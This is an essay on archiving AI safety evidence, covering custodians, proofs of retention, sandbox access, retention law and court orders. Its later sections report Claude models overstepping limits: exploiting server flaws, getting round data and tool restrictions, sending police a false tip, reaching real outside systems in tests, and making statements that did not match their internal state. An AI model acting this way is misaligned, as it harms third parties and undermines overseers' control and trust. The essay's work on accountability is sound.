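The company would also need records of the model's work. Suppose an internal model of Llama's size processes a trillion tokens in a year. Storing all its activations would take 1.3 million TB and cost almost $16 million a year. The tokens, at four bytes each, would take 4 TB and cost less than $50 a year. With the tokens and the weights, investigators could recompute the activations for the few hours that mattered. If a probe was monitoring the model, the company should keep the probe's scores too, to show whether it raised an alarm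 at the time. These logs would be full of confidential code and private messages, so they would need nearly as much protection as the weights.

### Proposals for archiving AI

Archivists have paid little attention to these questions. Kilbride wrote in *After the repository*, a post on the Digital Preservation Coalition's website, that preserving AI at a systemic level is "something we've barely even begun to think about".

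Johnson and Obradovich (2024) made an early proposal in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*. They call on developers and policymakers to find ways of retiring commercial models that balance developers' reasonable wish to restrict access to outdated models with the benefits to society of preserving technological developments and letting scientists compare versions. Vale, in *AI model history is being lost*, called this the only notable discussion of the subject that a search had turned up.

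The two interests conflict more over access than over storage, and a fixed delay before access, like those in biology and physics, could help reconcile them. The delay would have to be short enough for the answers to still be useful. Five years would be fine for a researcher comparing generations of models but too long for someone investigating a recent accident.

In April 2025, Thomas Padilla argued in *Inside Higher Ed* for preserving AI systems on historical grounds. According to the summary in *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025), archivists and historians have long preserved books, data and websites, but AI systems change constantly and outsiders can't see how they work, so future scholars may be unable to understand how AI shaped society. Padilla wants archivists to rethink their methods before the systems disappear.

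An archive planned only for historians could easily fail safety researchers, and vice versa, because the two groups need different things. A historian needs the whole product as people used it, including the hidden instructions, filters and search tools around the model, and could learn a lot from ordinary conversations. A safety researcher may need only the model itself, but needs exactly the right checkpoint and a way to read its activations.

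### Four possible custodians

The custodian could be the developer, an escrow agent, a public archive or a government institute. An escrow agent is a company that holds something for two parties and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Software customers already use escrow so that they can get a program's source code if its maker goes out of business.

| Custodian | Bankruptcy or sale | Independence | Security | Access for outsiders |
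|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Poor | Poor | Good, if old models get the same protection as new ones | The developer decides |
| Escrow agent | Good, if somebody has paid in advance and the contract binds a buyer | Fair; the developer usually pays | Fair; there is a second copy to steal | Only under the contract's conditions |
| Public archive | Good | Good | Unsuitable for secret or dangerous weights | Best |
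| Government institute | Good, but governments can cut its budget | Good towards the developer, less so towards the government | Potentially very good | Approved researchers, if the government allows it |

The developer is the natural first choice to hold the archive, since it already has the files, the hardware and the staff who understand them, and no new copy has to leave the company. But it also has a motive to lose a file that could prove one of its safety claims wrong. If the company fails, whoever winds it up has to raise money for creditors, and may sell the weights to a buyer who never promised to keep them, or stop paying to store models that nobody wants to buy. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models, but so far that promise comes from one company, with no named successor.

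Escrow can keep a model available after its developer goes bankrupt, if the contract is good enough. In an ordinary software escrow deal, the customer has a clear right to the code. A safety finding has no such customer, so the contract would have to name who may request the model and what counts as a good reason. The escrow agent should also test the model when it is deposited, by running it on sample prompts and checking that the activations match known values, because an unusable file might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

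Public archives suit open models and the smaller parts of an evidence package, but researchers rarely use them. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) assessed models that analyse maps and satellite images. It found 96.8% of them on GitHub, where owners can delete or hide their files, and only 1.6% in a permanent archive with a DOI. It recommends depositing code and weights in an archive such as Zenodo, which takes little effort. For a closed model, a public archive could still hold the prompts, labels, code and a hash of the weights.

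A government institute could offer secure premises and its own experts, and a company couldn't easily pressure it to drop an inquiry. Companies might reasonably worry that the government would use their models for other purposes, such as intelligence work. Secrecy rules might stop researchers from publishing. A developer that operates in many countries would have to decide which government to trust.

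No single custodian does well on all four tests, but encryption lets several share custody. The developer could encrypt the weights, give the file to an escrow agent, and split the key into three parts, any two of which would open it. The developer, the agent and a government institute would each hold one part. A thief who stole the file and the agent's part of the key still couldn't read the weights. If the developer went bankrupt, the other two could still recover the model. They could also do so against the developer's wishes, so the contract would have to say when they may. This seems the best arrangement for a closed model, provided the three parties are independent and periodically check that their parts still work.

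### Access without handing over the weights

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they need. They distinguish five kinds: getting responses from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting related material such as training data and snapshots from training. Behavioural evaluations often need only the model's responses. Work on internals often requires researchers to both inspect and modify them, as when Anthropic suppressed directions connected with evaluation awareness.

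Poor access had already led some researchers to drop projects. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build "research APIs" for trusted researchers, with stable model versions, token probabilities, fine-tuning and families of related models. Michaelov and colleagues also suggest the first two. But the recommended core features don't include reading activations, so outsiders still couldn't recheck a probe if a company built only those features. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how soon interpretability would be reliable enough for safety evaluations. Companies have since begun to use it for them, which makes the case for including activations stronger than it was in 2023.

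*Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses two other arrangements. In a verified-access programme, only researchers with suitable credentials may download the weights. In a sandbox, they work with the model on the custodian's computers and never hold the weights. A download is better for the checker, who can run any experiment and doesn't depend on the custodian afterwards. But the custodian can't take back downloaded weights, and a licence does little to prevent their misuse. The paper cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

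For dangerous models, a sandbox is the safer choice, and it can support almost all the checks in this field. A researcher could submit a script that runs the old prompts, reads the activations, applies the probe and returns the scores. The results would be small, so the custodian could limit each experiment to 1 MB of output. A dishonest researcher would then need about 140,000 experiments to smuggle out a model the size of Llama. Staff could also read the script and check the results before releasing them.

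The main weakness of the sandbox is that the custodian controls everything the researcher sees. If the custodian is also the developer, it could run a different model or turn down awkward requests. A fair procedure would let someone else choose the researchers, require written reasons for any refusal, and let researchers publish without the developer's approval, apart from a brief security review. The sandbox could also compute a hash of the weights at the start of each session, so researchers could compare it with the hash published with the original finding. They would still have to trust the software that computed the hash, unless an auditor had inspected the system.

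### Proving that a file still exists

Most outsiders will never enter the sandbox, so a company could delete a retired model without their knowing. A 2026 proposal called proof of retention would make this much harder to hide. When a developer retired a model, it would register a fingerprint of the model file, then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still had the file. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything about the file's contents. By the proposal's estimate, storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training.

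The storage estimate looks reasonable. Spread over thirty years, $10,000 is $333 a year, enough to store about 28 TB at AWS's archival rate. For a model that took $10 million to train, $10,000 would be 0.1% of the training cost. The estimate doesn't include the staff who would run the system.

Publishing the file's ordinary hash every year wouldn't work, because the company could write down the hash and delete the file. It has to answer a question that it couldn't have predicted. One way to do this uses a hash tree:

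1. The custodian encrypts the file and cuts it into small blocks. Llama's 140 GB would make about 34 million blocks of 4 KB.
2. It hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This is the root, which it publishes.
3. Each year, an unpredictable public number, such as the result of a lottery draw, determines which blocks it must produce.
4. The custodian publishes those blocks, with the 26 neighbouring hashes that connect each one to the root.
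5. Anyone can redo the hashing and see whether it leads to the published root.

If the custodian has lost a share f of the blocks, the chance that n random requests all miss the lost blocks is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a loss of 1%, 460 requests will include a missing block 99% of the time, and the whole answer takes up about 2.3 MB. A loss of one block would almost certainly go unnoticed but could still damage the model. To prevent this, the custodian can add redundant blocks at the start, so that any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild the file. Then only a loss of more than 10% matters, and 44 requests are enough to detect one 99% of the time. Since the blocks come from an encrypted file, publishing them doesn't disclose the weights. More advanced methods, called proofs of retrievability, can combine the requested blocks into a single short answer.

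The mathematics is well established, but it proves only that the custodian could produce the registered file when asked. The file might never have been the right model. A company could register a file full of zeros and keep it for thirty years. To rule this out, an auditor would have to run the model before registration, compare its responses with those of the public service, and watch the company compute the fingerprint. Under the proposal, companies could also publish a fingerprint when they first deploy a model, so that auditors could later match the registered file to the deployed model.

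The proof also doesn't show that the custodian still has the decryption key, the tokenizer or the software to run the model. It can't show how many copies exist, because a company with one copy can give the same answers as a company with five. A thief with a stolen copy can give the same answers too. The probes, SAEs and test data would each need their own fingerprint. Otherwise, the company could lose everything that connected the model to the finding and still pass the check.

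The proposal describes the method as safer than escrow because it never creates another copy. This lowers the risk of theft but makes losing the only copy more serious. If a company collapsed or a data centre burned down, the public would learn of the loss from a missing proof, too late to do anything about it. To guard against both theft and loss, a developer could put an encrypted second copy in escrow and require the escrow agent to publish proofs as well. Encrypting each copy with a different key would show that there are two, because neither custodian could produce its proofs from the other's copy.

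## Legal duties to keep evidence and legal duties to delete it

The AI safety laws of the EU, New York and California require developers to keep documents about their models, but not the models themselves. A developer can comply with all of these laws and still delete the weights, probes and activations behind a safety finding. Other laws and court orders may require the developer to delete them.

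This table shows which of the five kinds of check each rule would make possible. The rules in the last three rows come from drug research, so those rows give the nearest equivalent.

| Rule | What someone must keep | How long | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including test reports | 10 years from market placement | Reading the record |
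| The same, for logs | Automatic records of events | At least 6 months | Reading the record |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | At least 10 years from market placement | Reading the record |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.4 | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years | Reading the record |
| New York, as first signed | Tests and results, in enough detail to repeat the procedure | Deployment plus 5 years | Reading the record; testing another model; rerunning, if the weights survive |
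| New York's replacement, and California | The unredacted version of anything redacted | 5 years | Reading the record |
| US laboratory studies | Raw data, specimens and samples of the tested substance | Often 2 to 5 years | Recomputing and, in part, rerunning |
| US tests of generic drugs | Samples of the drugs tested | At least 5 years | Rerunning |
| EU clinical trials | The trial's master file | At least 25 years | Reading the record and recomputing |

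### Documentation and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

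Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, but sets no retention period. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there, and Article 54 requires the representative to keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are among the most advanced.

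Article 92 comes closest to allowing a recheck. It lets the Commission run its own evaluation of a model and request access through an API or other technical means, so its experts could in principle rerun a test on the original weights. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require companies to keep retired models in case the Commission asks for one.

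For high-risk systems, the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, including signed and dated test reports. The system must also log events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and until August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

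Six months is a short time to keep logs that might be needed in a safety dispute. Researchers reported the error in the deception probe's threshold the year after the probe came out, and by then a provider could have deleted logs from the original tests. The Act also doesn't generally require logs to contain the exact text a model received, and without that text, even someone with the weights couldn't recompute the activations.

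### What signatories to the Code of Practice must keep

The Code of Practice is more specific, but it binds only companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among the signatories. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

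Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. They must keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If the chapter covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, as seems likely, Anthropic must keep descriptions of its evaluations until at least September 2035, almost nine years after retiring the model. That should include the audit of the model's internals if Anthropic relied on it to assess the risks. But nobody can use a few pages describing a sparse autoencoder to find out when feature 462980 is active.

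Under the Code, the report that a signatory sends the AI Office before release must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss misconduct. If eight of 100 transcripts showed it, a random five would include at least one of them only about 35% of the time. Probably for this reason, the signatory must also send any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and must supply a larger random sample if the AI Office asks. The signatory therefore has a good reason to keep the full set of transcripts, although the Code doesn't specify for how long.

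Most companies on the list also signed the transparency chapter. As reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), it requires them to keep earlier versions of their general documentation until ten years after the model's release and to protect the documents from unintended alteration. The chapter has no equivalent requirements for the model's weights.

Measure 9.4 covers serious incidents involving a model, such as a death or a major security breach. The company must keep its relevant information about the incident for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the documentation, whichever is later. That information includes an analysis of the root cause, with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. One of the Code's recitals calls for record-keeping in advance because information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten,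 or fragmented" before the company notices the incident.

An investigator could use the stored inputs and outputs to check whether the company's account of an accident was consistent. To run a probe on them, the investigator would also need the weights, which Measure 9.4 doesn't require the company to keep.

### A security rule that can favour deletion

Commitment 6 is the only part of the Code that deals directly with stored weights, and its purpose is to prevent theft. It requires signatories to protect a model against unauthorised access and release until they either publish its weights or securely delete them. This duty continues after a model is retired, so a company that keeps the unpublished weights must go on protecting them.

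A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. This removes much of the incentive to delete, because downloadable models have recently caught up with closed ones in well under a year. By the time a company retires an ordinary model, the exemption may already apply.

The incentive to delete is strongest for models that remain unusually capable or dangerous. In Haggstrom's bioweapons example, it may be years before a downloadable model matches the dangerous one, and publishing the dangerous model's weights would be reckless, so deletion is the only quick way for the company to end its obligations under Commitment 6. The same applies to a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

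A large developer can probably guard one more model at little extra cost, so the rule is more likely to matter to a company that is leaving the business or short of money, or to an escrow agent deciding whether to accept a copy. The Code doesn't tell anyone to delete a model. Even when a company finds a model's risks unacceptable, the Code's remedies are to restrict, withdraw or recall the model and add safeguards.

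### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to requiring the most useful safety records of any AI law discussed here. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* preserves the version she signed. That version required large developers to record their safety tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

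For a deception probe, sufficient detail would arguably include the prompts, layer, token positions, threshold and scoring code, because nobody could repeat the procedure without them. These items make up most of the evidence package. The main omission was the model itself, so a third party with the records could have run the same test on another model, but on the original only if the weights still existed and the developer allowed it.

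Counting from the end of deployment also preserves records for longer than the EU's approach when a model stays in use for many years. If a company offered a model for eight years, the Code's ten-year period would end only two years after the model's retirement, while New York's rule would have required the company to keep records for five. For a model in use for just over a year, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Code's period ends later.

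An earlier draft of the bill, the New York State Senate's "A" print, would have required a yearly independent audit by someone with access to unredacted material. The developer would have had to keep the auditor's report for as long as the test records. The audit requirement was removed before Hochul signed the bill.

Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed and replaced the original text and moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

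The first version apparently came into force on March 19, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* and on Counsel Stack's copy. If so, New York's duty to keep replicable test records lasted eight days.

The replacement has no such duty. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention clause is in the enacted text in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), and was still in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) in late October.

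The clause covers only redacted information, so a developer that redacts nothing has nothing to keep under it. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can also leave out the prompts, thresholds and raw scores, and the clause doesn't apply to information that was never in the document. The text doesn't specify when the five years begin.

Enforcement is weak too. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large developers and only for listed failures, such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident. Failing to keep the unredacted version isn't on the list. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, so if the framework promises to preserve the evidence behind the developer's safety findings, the state could enforce that promise.

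New York may still add to these rules. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations and consider further reporting requirements, including for information about incidents after they happen. It is less clear whether the office could require companies to keep test data they don't have to report. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Large developers must register by January 1.

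### California, Illinois and further proposals

The clause in New York's replacement comes almost word for word from California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the clause, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the rule doesn't cover a model trained with less computing, however capable it is. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but neither law expressly requires them to preserve the model involved.

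Illinois has revived the audit requirement that New York dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). They cover compliance with the law, so an auditor won't necessarily repeat any safety test, but they give companies a practical reason to keep their records between audits.

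In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). All these state laws face some risk of federal challenge. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT, which considers the New York and California laws likely targets.

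### Drug research: keeping the evidence itself

In the 1970s, US inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested the safety of drugs and pesticides for many companies, had fabricated results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which cover animal studies and other laboratory tests of product safety.

Under these rules, a laboratory must keep its raw data, meaning the original records "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". It must also keep most specimens, such as slides of animal tissue, and for studies longer than four weeks it must keep samples from each batch of the substance it tested. Each has a rough counterpart in a safety finding:

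- **Raw data** correspond to the individual responses and scores, which let a checker redo the statistics.
- **Tissue slides** correspond to stored activations. A pathologist can examine an old slide for something the original team didn't look for, just as a researcher can apply a new probe to old activations.
- **Samples of the substance** correspond to the weights, because they let an inspector establish what the laboratory really tested.

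A laboratory need only keep the material for the shortest period that applies, such as two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the results. It may discard fragile specimens once they are too degraded to evaluate, but this exception would rarely help an AI developer, who can copy weights perfectly. The rules also address two causes of loss at NASA and JADE. Every archive must have a named person in charge, and if a laboratory closes, its material must go to the archives of the company that commissioned the study.

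The FDA's rules for generic drugs are an even closer match. A generic drug maker has to show that its product reaches the bloodstream in much the same way as the original. In the late 1980s, investigators found that some manufacturers had submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of their own. The FDA now requires that samples of both drugs be kept for at least five years, in quantities large enough to repeat the standard quality tests five times. The laboratory that ran the study normally holds them, so the manufacturer can't swap them later. In the AI equivalent, an outside evaluator or escrow agent would hold an encrypted copy of the exact checkpoint that passed the tests.

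EU rules for clinical trials rely more on documents but require keeping them for much longer. Regulation 536/2014 requires the trial's sponsor and investigators to archive a master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. Inspectors must be able to use the file to verify how the trial was run and how good its data are. The file must stay complete and legible, and any change to it must be traceable. A company that takes over ownership of the file also takes over responsibility for keeping it. A similar clause would close one of the gaps in Anthropic's promise to preserve its models, which doesn't say what a buyer would have to do.

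Drug companies have a strong reason to comply, since they can't sell a new drug without approval and the FDA can disregard studies from a laboratory that breaks the rules. New York and California don't require approval before an AI model is released, so a developer with poor records can still launch its model.

### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has repeatedly ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. This remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained or used unlawfully.

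| Company | Year of the order or settlement | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and deletion | Photos of users who had left, face data, and models trained on users' photos |
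| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any models built with them |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

According to the FTC, Rite Aid's system made more false matches in areas with mostly Black or Asian residents. The FTC's public complaint describes many of these failures. But once the pharmacy chain deletes the images and algorithms as ordered, researchers can't rerun the system to find out what caused the bias or test whether a newer method would have caught it.

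The people whose faces were in those images had a good claim to have them destroyed, and most didn't need a researcher to explain anything first. FTC orders commonly let a company keep material that a court or government agency requires. An agency that wanted to examine a model could therefore do so before it was destroyed or ask for a sealed copy, though nothing obliges the agency to consider this in time.

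The four cases involved fairly specialised systems. Destroying a large language model because of a small part of its training data would cost the developer far more, so regulators may prefer a milder remedy. If they did order destruction, the developer could usually still keep the documentation, the hash and the scores, but could keep the weights for a later safety check only if the order allowed it.

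### Personal data and pirated books

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for instance when they withdraw their consent or a company has used the data unlawfully. In an evidence package, the items most exposed to erasure requests are real users' conversations and the activations computed from them. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using invented prompts, like those in the deception probe's training data.

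It is less clear whether the weights themselves contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, even if its training data included some. Later that year, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that regulators must decide case by case, based on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. It also listed erasing the whole model among the measures a regulator could impose if a company developed it unlawfully.

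The right to erasure has exceptions that could help an archive. It doesn't apply when a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law or to defend a legal claim, or when erasure would make scientific research or archiving in the public interest impossible or seriously impair it. A company would struggle to rely on these exceptions if it kept every conversation in case it became useful, but would have a much better chance if it kept only a small, well-protected set of transcripts behind one published finding. A law requiring companies to keep such evidence would make their legal position even clearer, because they could cite a specific obligation.

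Copyright can also require deletion. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, unless it has another legal duty to keep them.

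The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy any models, so reruns and stored activations are unaffected. Its effect on safety research is probably small. If some of the files had gone into a training run, Anthropic could reduce the loss by keeping a list of titles. Someone could then find lawful copies of the same books, though the files might differ.

### When a lawsuit requires preservation

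Litigation can create a duty to keep the model itself. In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence. If the dispute concerns what a model did, its weights may well be relevant, and the duty can cover everything else in an evidence package, including probes and activations. If the company deliberately destroys electronic evidence so that the other side can't use it, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable. The duty applies only when someone has sued or is likely to, so an academic dispute over a threshold wouldn't normally trigger it. By the time people harmed by a model find a lawyer, the company may have deleted the checkpoint in the ordinary course of business.

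In 2025, such a duty conflicted with users' right to delete their data. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after users deleted them. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or privacy laws might require it to erase.

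The publishers worried that relevant conversations might be among those being deleted. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, almost none of whom were involved in the case. A district judge upheld the order in June. Business customers on certain plans were exempt, but most ordinary users could no longer permanently delete a conversation.

The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement, though OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved under the order. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. A sample chosen earlier might have met the publishers' needs without keeping everyone's deleted chats for months.

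The order covered ChatGPT's output but not the models that produced it. In its original complaint, the Times asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that contained its articles. If a court granted such a request without an exception for research, OpenAI would have to destroy the models that produced the output it had been ordered to keep.

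## Should AI developers be obliged to keep safety evidence?

The law mostly obliges developers to keep documents about their models, and leaves it to them whether to keep the models, probes and transcripts. The argument for a wider duty has five premises:

1. Developers decide whether to release and keep using models partly on the strength of safety findings.
2. Some of those findings will turn out to be wrong or incomplete.
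3. Later checks can reveal this.
4. Nobody can recreate the objects that those checks need.
5. Developers have too little reason to keep and share these objects unprompted.

Even if all five premises are true, a duty to keep safety evidence makes sense only if it does less harm than the mistakes it would expose. The objections about theft, privacy and cost therefore matter as much as the premises.

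### How much decisions depend on the evidence

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that includes its "determinations about whether to continue AI development and deployment". The company adds safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, so a finding that a model is below one affects how well the company protects it. Anthropic also uses evidence from a model's internals after release, in the newest version of its filter against dangerous requests, which uses probes on the model's activations.

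Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

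This weakens the argument for archiving internals, at least for now. If the conclusion rests mainly on what the models can't do, a checker needs the ability tests more than the probes. But limited ability becomes less reassuring as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Once a model can do serious harm, its developer has to show that it won't, and evidence from the internals becomes more important.

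Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A later reader with only the public version would probably be too optimistic, so an archive needs the unredacted one. Even with the internal version, METR's review relied entirely on what Anthropic had written.

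A company that tells the public a risk is low should be able to produce its evidence, whether or not that evidence changed its plans. A sceptic might say that companies decide first and write the justification afterwards. The August report covers models that existed by July 15, and METR's review came out three months after that date. Outsiders can't tell how much the findings influenced any decision.

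### Findings that were wrong, and how long it took to notice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

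In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip arrived on July 18 and doesn't seem to have diverted police resources, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover it (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

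An incident like this doesn't necessarily refute a safety finding, but other cases do. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real outside systems during security tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had been reckless, and that their reasoning had been biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

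According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months. The new rating was still no higher than "low". In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report and found that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

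These examples show that some safety findings are wrong, including findings about dangerous behaviour. Nobody knows what share are wrong, because nobody has rechecked a representative sample. Most of the examples come from Anthropic because it publishes its mistakes, so they don't show that it makes more mistakes than other companies.

These delays also give a lower limit on how long records must last, because a record has to survive until somebody notices the problem and the investigation ends.

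| Problem | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|
| False tip to the police | More than 2 months |
| Security incident in January 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| Gap in a classifier | About 11 months |

Anthropic found the January incident, the fourth of its kind, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. A company that kept test transcripts for only six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk logs, would have deleted the transcript before anyone knew it was important. METR's agreement to investigate ran for an initial eight weeks, so the records had to last at least about nine months. The classifier gap, plus some time for an investigation, raises that to about a year.

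The right retention period is almost certainly longer than a year. The table includes only problems that somebody found. A fault that stays hidden for three years may not be discovered until 2029, and may never be discovered if the company has deleted the records by then.

### What later checks have revealed

Anthropic changed its mind about the security incidents because it had kept the transcripts and the models. After finding the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no further cases as severe as the four already known.

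The company also reran the models from chosen points in the stored transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on what Claude Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analyses of its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements didn't match its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

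This is good evidence that rechecking works, though the reruns contributed more than the activations did. The developer also did the checks itself, within months, while the models were fairly new. For checks made decades later, the best evidence still comes from physics experiments such as JADE.

Outside organisations have also begun to do this work, so a duty that applied only to developers could miss their test transcripts. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report by the institute. The evidence was split between them because the institute had run the tests and Anthropic had the weights. Where they are available, Anthropic's outside evaluators also use settings that prevent Anthropic from storing their test content.

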